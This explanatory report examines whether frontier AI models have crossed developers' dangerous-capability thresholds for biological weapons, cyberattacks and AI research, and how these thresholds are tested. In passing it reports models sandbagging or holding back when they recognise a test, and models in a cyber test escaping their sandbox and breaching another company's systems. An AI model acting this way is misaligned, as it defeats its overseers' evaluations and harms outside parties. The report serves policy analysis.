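# Whether frontier AI models have begun to cross dangerous-capability thresholds

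## What dangerous-capability thresholds are and why developers set them

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance by an AI developer, at which a model could help cause severe harm unless the developer strengthens its safeguards. These thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Most of the abilities also have good uses. A model that can explain to a student why a laboratory procedure failed can explain the same thing to someone trying to grow a pathogen, and a model that finds software flaws for the people who repair them can also find them for thieves.

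Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, policies that also state what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a policy by December 2025, nine of which used capability thresholds. The thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

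Some of this is no longer voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet these rules, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. This report focuses on the thresholds in the companies' own frameworks, which address much larger disasters.

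Developers have practical reasons to set the levels beforehand. Safeguards take time to build, and a company that waits until a model is finished has to decide, under commercial pressure, whether its own product is too dangerous to sell. Safeguards are any measures that limit misuse or theft of a model, or unauthorised action by it. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers), monitoring, restricted access, and security around the weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model and strip out its refusals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the pressure that earlier versions put on the company's own teams as one of the policy's successes.

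### From a harm to a threshold

A developer sets a threshold by working backwards from a severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The developer then maps the threat pathway, which is the steps by which somebody could get from intending that harm to causing it. For a biological weapon, the person must choose an agent, obtain it, produce enough of it and release it. Most people who wanted to do this would fail at some step, and the developer tries to identify which. If they would fail for lack of know-how, the ability to supply that know-how becomes the threshold, because a model with that ability removes the obstacle. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs for one of these pathways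 to end in severe harm.

Biology has two thresholds because different people get stuck at different steps. Someone with an undergraduate science degree usually lacks the practical skill to make even a well-known weapon, and a model past the novice threshold would make up for that. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs has more skill, but to invent a weapon it would need one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world, or a model past the expert threshold.

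Skilled labour is scarce in cybersecurity, so an attacker can work on only so many targets at once. Automation raises that limit. The AI research pathway differs from these because it doesn't require a malicious actor. If models take over the work of AI researchers, models may improve faster, and all the other dangers could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons ahead of nuclear ones because building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which no model can supply, and because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so a company cannot fully study the problem by itself. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if there is a plausible causal path to the harm, the relevant ability can be measured, and the harm would be severe enough. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be new,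 meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.

That last condition concerns uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available to them. The amount of uplift depends heavily on which tools the model is compared with. OpenAI's novice threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, Anthropic's expert threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google's misuse thresholds use a world without generative AI. Almost any new model offers only a little uplift over last year's, so many small increases could take the field past a threshold without any one of them looking alarming. A fixed baseline captures their total. One drawback is that a model can give large uplift over 2021 and still add almost nothing to what a rival's model already offers.

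### Testing for the ability

Developers can't test the weapons thresholds directly, because that would mean giving a novice a model and seeing whether they build a weapon. They rely instead on indicator tests, whose scores can signal that a model may have reached a threshold. A test might ask the model about failed experiments or have it try to break into a practice network. Low scores tend to be more informative than high ones. OpenAI explains that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but passing them doesn't mean a model has reached it.

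Even a low score means little unless the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability. This effort is called elicitation, and it involves tools, prompts and computing budget. Commercial models refuse many dangerous questions, which can hide what they are able to do, so testers often use a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought a large underestimate unlikely.

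OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. It also accounts for possible sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. In that case, the company either finds a test that overcomes the problem or assumes a conservative upper bound on the model's capability. Google makes an exception for AI research. It does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into that than it does, so it may take its own rate of progress as evidence.

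Dangerous-capability thresholds leave room for judgement. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests that it had specified in advance. The company dropped that approach in October 2024, saying that such tests could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early.

### The thresholds now in force

The table uses several technical terms. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about, and an exploit is a way to take advantage of a flaw. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A safety case is an argument, open to scrutiny, that a developer has reduced a risk to an acceptable level. The numbered security levels come from RAND, an American research institute. The higher the level, the stronger the attackers that a company's defences should be able to keep from getting the model's weights. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory,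 calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

| Threshold | Ability that counts as reaching it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1, novice threshold) | Can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards: classifiers, access controls, constant testing for ways around them, security for the weights |
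| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2, expert threshold) | Can substitute for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to new weapons on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, so that a well-resourced team can go from design to use without them | Safeguards at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detecting and answering the worst threats |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks for misalignment, outside review of risk reports |
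| OpenAI: biology, High (novice threshold) | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI: biology, Critical (expert threshold) | Can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, with laboratory equipment attached, can carry out the whole making of a regulated or novel biological threat alone | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
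| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | As for biology, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | With tools, finds zero-days of every severity and builds working exploits for them in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention; or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | Halt, as for biology |
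| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, High | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024 | High-standard security |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, Critical | Is a superhuman research scientist; or brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months | Halt, as for biology |
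| Google: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift, level 1 | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Safety case and internal approval before outside release; security level 2+ |
| Google: cyber uplift, level 1 | Gives enough uplift in high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same |
| Google: AI research, acceleration level 1 | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress has accelerated substantially from its historical rate | Safety case and approval before outside release and before high-risk internal use; security level 3 |
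| Google: AI research, automation level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | The same, with security level 4 |
| Google: alert thresholds | Lie slightly below each Critical Capability Level, so that a model doesn't pass the level unnoticed between two assessments | Assess how close the model is and draw up a response plan |

A response plan does not have to include new safeguards. If Google judges that a model is still far from the level and that its risks are acceptable, it may just move the alert threshold. Google also has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, and lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic has an additional threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, but none for cybersecurity.

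The entries in the right-hand column do not bind the three companies equally. Anthropic's entries are plans. Since February 2026, it has separated what it expects to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and for the expert threshold they include security at about level 4. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Google's security levels are also recommendations, and it may accept weaker security if other developers' comparable models are no better protected.

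OpenAI's entries come from an April 2025 text. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it was still applying the existing thresholds.

### Protection, risk and halting

News coverage often uses an older vocabulary, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Since October 2024, an ASL has meant a set of safeguards rather than a grade of danger, and the ability that calls for those safeguards has had a separate name. Before then, Anthropic also applied the levels to models, which is where phrases like "an ASL-3 model" come from. Its current policy, of July 2026, keeps the levels only as labels for safeguards already in place, such as the ASL-3 package it first switched on in May 2025. Anthropic no longer lists the controls that future levels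 would need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it sets out what a developer should be able to argue about its models' safety and which attackers the argument has to cover.

Capability also differs from risk. A model that can write working exploits has the same capability whether ten vetted employees use it on an isolated machine or anyone can download it, but the risk is much greater in the second case. Google assesses both "inherent" risk, which is the harm a model could contribute to without safeguards, and "residual" risk, which is what remains once safeguards are in place. Residual risk depends on how well the safeguards hold, how many people have access, and how often people have attempted that kind of misuse.

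It also depends on what rival models offer. Google reasons that one more release probably adds little risk if an equally able model with weaker safeguards is already public. That may be true of any single release, but if every company argues this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Anthropic's policy allows the same argument, but the board and the company's oversight trust must approve any decision in which it plays a major role.

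Thresholds also differ in whether crossing them calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, published with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI in 2025, includes both kinds. A yellow line is an early warning that a developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. A red line marks intolerable risk, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend deployment, development or both.

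Most thresholds in the table are yellow lines. OpenAI's High levels allow release once the safeguards are ready, and Google's levels mainly set conditions on release and on risky internal use. Anthropic once promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now commits to delay only in particular circumstances, for instance when it has a model past its AI research threshold and a clear lead over its competitors. It can still choose to pause at other times.

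OpenAI's Critical levels come closest to red lines, but the company can proceed past them once it has specified good enough safeguards. The first real case was Astra, a model that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company took this to require stronger safeguards during development and before release. It had already paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some of Astra's training continued under the stronger safeguards.

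Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can therefore lead to anything from tighter security for its weights to a pause in training. Have today's models crossed any of these thresholds? If they have, can they cause or enable severe harm themselves, or do people study them because the lessons should hold for later, more dangerous models?

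## What it means to say that a model has crossed a threshold

Whether today's models have crossed a threshold depends partly on what "crossed" means. People use the word for at least four claims:

- The developer can't rule out that the model has the ability.
- The model has scored above a set mark on an indicator test.
- The developer states that the model meets the threshold.
- The ability has shown up in practice, because people achieved something with the model that they couldn't achieve without it, or because a model did the thing itself to real systems.

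Only the last is direct evidence of the ability, and it doesn't follow from any of the others. A developer that says it can't rule out the ability is describing the limits of its own knowledge, and it could say the same if it had run no tests at all.

A high test score shows that the model can do the test, but not whether the skill carries over to practice. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, compares two biology results. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage task. Protocol writing is a sensible thing to test, but nobody could have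 predicted the laboratory result from it.

Even a developer's unqualified statement that a model has crossed a threshold is a judgement based on indirect evidence. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has stated that Claude Mythos 5 meets the novice threshold in biology. Anthropic reached that view without watching a novice build a weapon. When OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets" for Astra's cyber abilities, the change was in the company's confidence, regardless of what had happened outside its tests.

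Cybersecurity offers more direct evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the process. CSIS treats the incident as an early real case of dangerous ability combined with loss of control. Whether such a case meets a particular threshold is still a matter of judgment, since OpenAI's Critical level concerns many hardened systems and this incident involved one company. Evidence this direct is rare in biology. The biosecurity group SecureBio argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological risk is harder to observe and measure than cyber risk.

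### Claude Opus 4 and AI Safety Level 3

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic protected with its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could no longer rule out that the model needed these safeguards, but had not determined whether it did. Anthropic did not say that the model had reached the novice threshold.

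Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Inconclusive results were therefore enough to require the safeguards.

Anthropic made the decision before it had the results. It had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, but had noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. After launching that model, it decided to protect its next top model whether or not it had established the need. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed, and it expected their first version to have faults that only practice would reveal.

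The test results gave Anthropic more reason to apply the safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on several of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found its performance qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not come near the threshold. For Opus 4, Anthropic ruled out a need for ASL-4, the next level of protection, but left open whether the model could significantly help a novice. It said that it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold.

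In an interview with *Time*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, discussed an attempt to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and said that the company's modelling "suggests that this might be possible". The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). It is more alarming than anything in Anthropic's explanation of the safeguards, though Kaplan also hedged by saying "might".

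Anthropic based its safeguards on advice from experts, who said that most of the danger lay in long processes in which a person would return to the model repeatedly, and that one leaked fact would matter little. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a system's protections. It trained separate language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless requests. These classifiers block a narrow range of material, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also uses slower monitoring to find what they missed, and pays bounties to people who report new jailbreaks. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers against a new jailbreak within days to weeks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research.

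Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, mainly from sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, access requires two people's approval, and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because a model's weights are so large, stealing them under a tight limit would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

Calling the step a precaution also affected which of Anthropic's earlier commitments applied. In 2023, the company had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give warning of ASL-4. Lovely pointed out that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out had ASL-4 capability thresholds but lacked those detailed tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. One reader asked whether the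 company had technically broken its promise, since it had only treated Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. That is a fair but awkward question, because a company can get credit for caution by calling a designation precautionary while leaving open whether its other commitments apply.

### ChatGPT agent and the problem of small steps

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the system as having reached the novice threshold in biology, which it calls High. It acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

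Anthropic had pointed to a clear jump over its previous model, whereas OpenAI argued from an accumulation of small increases. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and the new one was a little better. When gains are this gradual, a company that waits for a dramatic result before treating a threshold as crossed might never see one.

The same reasoning makes the date of the designation look somewhat arbitrary. Outside testers from SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier model o3, but did better on tasks that benefited from finding and combining many sources. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that OpenAI hadn't ruled out the dangerous ability in o3 either. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI never explained why it thought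 the model still gave no meaningful uplift. If the post is right, the designation shows when OpenAI changed how it treated the evidence, and its models may have gained the ability earlier or may not have it at all.

The designation still had practical consequences. The post notes that OpenAI was for the first time calling a system safe because of its safeguards rather than because it lacked dangerous abilities. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI speaker as saying that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could say for sure what it enabled. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. OpenAI then used almost the same wording in *GPT-5*, the system card for its next major model. That was probably hard to avoid, since a company that adds safeguards to one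 model because it can't rule out a danger needs new evidence before it can remove them from a more capable one.

### Google's alerts

Google sets its alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels, so an alert indicates that a model is close to a critical level, not that it has reached one. Alerts are easy to misread. In 2025, Google's review of Deep Think, a version of Gemini for hard reasoning problems, raised an early warning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* mentioned the early warning in its headline, but said in the text that the model had crossed "a critical threshold". Google uses "critical" for the level above the alert.

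Google has raised alerts in cybersecurity too, including one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google published its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February. According to ConductAtlas' summary, also titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber abilities but not the critical level. In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that the company had still not reached a critical level and would not launch if it did so without appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

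Google and Anthropic started from different defaults. Google considers a model acceptable to deploy if its assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the levels. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to establish that a model was far enough from the threshold. The same inconclusive results could therefore lead to full safeguards at Anthropic but an alert and then a closer look at Google. Readers can learn little about whose model is more dangerous from the two companies' announcements unless they also compare these rules.

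On 30 September 2026, Google gave only a restricted group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's latest Gemini safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), followed in October and assesses Argon separately against Google's critical levels and the lower tracked levels.

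The restriction on Argon doesn't by itself show that the model crossed a threshold, because a company can withhold a model for other reasons. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model states that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. General release doesn't show that a model is below a threshold either, since Google's framework lets a model past a critical level go on sale if the safeguards are good enough. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's November release of another model to developers, businesses and consumers, but that release alone doesn't place Carbon below any threshold.

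### Acting without proof

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance its new model has crossed the novice threshold. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If it has, selling it with ordinary safeguards creates a 1% chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. Stronger safeguards would prevent 60% of that loss and cost $50 million in computing, staff time and lost business.

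The safeguards are worth having if

*p × r × L > C*

where *p* is the probability that the model has crossed, *r* the share of the loss that the safeguards prevent, *L* the expected loss if it has crossed and has only ordinary safeguards, and *C* the cost of the stronger ones. Here the left side is 0.05 × 0.6 × $10 billion, or $300 million, six times the cost. The break-even probability is *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*), about 0.8%. A developer that was 99% sure its model had not crossed should still turn the safeguards on.

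It can be right to act on a possibility that is probably false, as people do when they insure a house. This holds when the loss would be very large compared with the burden of protection and the protection works reasonably well. The most convincing proof here would be an attack, so waiting for proof would also be a strange policy.

This conclusion depends heavily on guesses, though. If the expected loss were $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the break-even probability would rise to about 8%, and the developer's 5% would no longer justify the expense. The conclusion also depends on the precaution. If stopping the release would prevent the whole $10 billion loss but cost $6 billion in forgone benefits, the developer would need to think it at least 60% likely that the model had crossed the threshold. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a good reason to run a classifier but a much weaker reason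 to stop a release, which may be why developers use the phrase mostly for thresholds that call for safeguards.

A company also doesn't bear most of the damage from an attack. If it expected to pay for a twentieth of the harm, the safeguards in the example would save it $15 million and cost it $50 million. It would save money by leaving them off, at everyone else's expense. This is partly why advance commitments and laws are useful.

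An outsider can conclude very little about a model from the news that its developer has activated the safeguards. Suppose the developer would activate them 99% of the time if the model had crossed the threshold and 80% of the time if it hadn't, because its tests so rarely settle the matter. By Bayes' rule, an outsider who started at 5% should move to about 6%. The announcement would be strong evidence only if developers seldom made it about models that haven't crossed, and a cautious developer makes it about such models often. Anthropic's wish to practise with its safeguards weakens the evidence further, because it would be a reason to activate them even if the chance of crossing were zero.

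The test results that a company publishes with its announcement may well be informative. Outsiders should judge those results on their merits and not count the company's decision to be careful as additional evidence.

### Do developers exaggerate the danger or understate it?

Companies may profit from sounding dangerous, because saying that a product is too powerful for the public praises it and suggests to investors and governments that the company is ahead. This raises the suspicion that the hedged language in system cards is disguised advertising.

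The claim that companies advertise danger has some merit, especially for interviews and launch announcements, which require no safeguards. A designation is more burdensome, because classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate work, and the company may have to delay a release to meet the threshold's requirements. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group, describe an opposite incentive in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). Developers could gain from testing too little or under-reporting what they find, since this would spare them safety work. The o3 case also fits badly with a campaign to advertise danger, since OpenAI didn't designate the model High even though it beat nearly all the specialists.

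The same company could have incentives both to exaggerate what its model can do and to conceal it. Its marketing staff might welcome an alarming headline, while its product staff might want to avoid adding another safeguard. Neither incentive is evidence of the model's actual capabilities. Ho and Berg suggest putting more trust in tests by outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This addresses both exaggeration and concealment, as long as the outsiders get access to the latest models before release.

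*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* raises the opposite worry, that findings will be biased towards "not crossed" even when developers act in good faith. A developer needs evidence close to the complete development of a weapon to conclude that a model has passed the expert threshold, and it can't ethically collect that evidence. But it can conclude that the model hasn't passed by naming just one part of the process that is missing or uncertain. Any test that stops short of developing a weapon can therefore be judged "suggestive but insufficient".

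Part of this asymmetry is justified. If a weapon requires every step in a chain, one step that neither the model nor its user can manage is enough to prevent it. But a developer shouldn't assume that an untested step is one the model can't do, so a "not crossed" verdict should rest on a failure that testers have observed. Anthropic did point to observed weaknesses in Claude Mythos Preview, such as poor judgement about which plans were feasible. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of a later model, also offers some reassurance. It agreed with Anthropic that the later model probably didn't cross the expert threshold, but added that this finding depended too heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts.

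The tilt also isn't universal. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was far enough below the novice threshold, so missing evidence was a reason to add protections. When developers write the rule, they choose whether uncertainty counts for or against a model.

### Why testing often can't settle it

Much of the uncertainty comes from the tests. Ho and Berg looked at how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These tests are cheap to run and allow comparisons between models, but models soon score near the maximum on most of them.

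On a saturated test, a model that is barely good enough for full marks gets the same score as one that is far better. The test can therefore no longer show that a model is safely below a threshold, or how far above it the model might be. *Smokey, this is not 'Nam* quotes Anthropic acknowledging that Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations".

Test questions usually leave out much of what makes the real task hard, such as physical skill and access to a laboratory, so full marks are not necessarily alarming. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests of mid-2025 were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests couldn't rule out that possibility either. These conclusions are consistent because a company can have good reason to take precautions before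 a danger is proven.

The threshold set for a test can be as doubtful as the score. In one of Anthropic's trials for Opus 4, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. The internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. Ho and Berg pointed out that this comes to 125%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Without it, outsiders can learn almost nothing from whether a model passes the threshold.

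Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed. Instead of working through long series of searches and calculations, it began answering after one short step, often of about 15 seconds. Its scores on the affected questions fell below o3's. The testers noticed, but they could easily have mistaken a less obvious fault for a lack of ability. Scores sometimes overstate a model's reasoning too, because a system that can search the web may find the answer to a test question instead of working it out.

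A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes models that notice this and hold back harmful behaviour. In a capability test, a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and testers could mistake this for inability. Ordinary elicitation may not help, because giving a model better tools doesn't make it try harder. Google gives the problem its own part of the biology chapter in the Argon report. A model that knows it is being tested doesn't necessarily underperform, but a low score is less reassuring than it used to be because the model might have done so.

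Even when test results are clear, a threshold's wording can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed it. In April 2026, Anthropic's expert threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons with effects far beyond those of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this threshold because they made such teams more productive in general. It had meant a larger degree of help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text. The current version, which refers to substituting for scarce experts, is much closer to that meaning.

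This was probably a correction rather than an evasion, since a threshold that any good research assistant passes is useless as a warning. But a model that crossed the threshold as first worded could fall below it under the new wording, even though its capabilities were the same. A revision can also bring more models over a threshold. When Anthropic revised its threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, it believed that the new version would include several of its past models. Anyone comparing reports of crossed thresholds from different years therefore has to check whether the definition changed.

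### From pass or fail to an overall judgement

Problems like these led Anthropic to adopt a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the previous version, the company had to decide whether each model needed a particular safety level, and it sorted its tests by whether they could rule a threshold in or out. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* recounts that Anthropic, in explaining the new policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a developer might spend a long time without a clear line between safe and dangerous.

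Anthropic still has to address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it now gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk, which considers the model's abilities, how people might misuse it, and how strong the safeguards are. It publishes these assessments in regular risk reports that cover all its models, and uses system cards to explain what a new model changes.

Mythos Preview was the first model to go through this process. Anthropic found it hard to determine with confidence whether the model passed the novice threshold. It applied strong classifiers anyway and judged the remaining risk from known weapons to be "very low but not negligible". The old system would have produced a safety level, which is easier to report but hides the difference between a model that just misses a threshold and one that is far below it.

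The new approach is closer to what people care about, the chance of a disaster, but it is harder to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that a threshold defined by risk measures the danger directly, but that developers struggle to apply one reliably because future risks are so uncertain. Anthropic admits that its judgements about capability increasingly depend on trends and on its staff's impressions, which it calls "inherently subjective". It also says that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has the necessary safeguards, because the answer then matters less to its overall assessment. This saves effort, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

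Critics had worried about Anthropic's discretion even before the change. In 2025, Lovely asked what a commitment meant if a company could reverse it without public scrutiny. Anthropic answered that its board must approve any change, in consultation with its oversight trust. That is a real procedure, but everyone involved is part of Anthropic's own governance.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* accepts that there is a grey area but objects to letting the developer decide how to respond within it. Anthropic took protective measures for Mythos 5 at the expert level even though it had concluded that the model did not cross that threshold. The post approves of this caution but notes that no advance commitment had triggered it. It proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, tied to measurements such as how quickly people finish a task in an uplift trial or how much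 human correction the model needs. The company would set the margins before seeing the results and would then have to justify not escalating. Google's alert thresholds are already somewhat similar, but Google can move an alert after a model has set it off.

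## Helping a novice make a known biological weapon

The novice threshold concerns what people can do with a model's help, so the best evidence would come from watching novices work with one. Since nobody can let novices make a weapon, researchers test parts of the problem. They ask models about failed laboratory work, have novices answer questions or write plans with a model's help, and in a few cases put novices in a real laboratory with harmless materials. The laboratory studies come closest to testing the threshold directly, but they are slow and expensive, so there are few of them and the models they used are old.

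The first studies of people, from early 2024, used models that are now several generations old and involved no laboratory work. RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, and its judges found no significant difference between teams that had a chatbot and teams that had only the internet. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

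### Questions about failed experiments

OpenAI thinks one of the main things holding novices back is a lack of wet-lab skill, the ability to carry out experiments on real biological samples. It is especially interested in troubleshooting and in tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and seldom write down. The four indicator tests for the novice threshold in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore mostly concern laboratory work that has gone wrong.

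The best-known evaluation is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions from SecureBio that virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the questions cover methods that could be misused but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The report uses only the questions without images.

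SecureBio recruited 36 expert virologists for comparison, and they answered 22.1% of the questions correctly on average. OpenAI set its mark at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Strict marking makes these figures look poor for specialists, because an answer counts only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. For example, someone with a 78% chance of judging each statement correctly, independently of the others, would get all six right only about 22% of the time. At 91% per statement, that rises to 57%, so a moderate advantage on single statements can more than double the final score.

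OpenAI's other three tests work as follows:

- ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions. Each takes a common published procedure, introduces a serious error, describes the result and asks how to fix it. OpenAI compared the model with 19 scientists who had PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.
- The tacit knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They cover all five stages of creating a biological threat, and the answers should be obscure to anyone who hasn't tried the procedure or doesn't know people in the field. The mark is the score that experts get if the most common expert answer to each question counts as theirs.
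- TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online. Twelve experts with PhDs provided the comparison.

| Test | Mark set from experts | Astra's score as answered | Astra's score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
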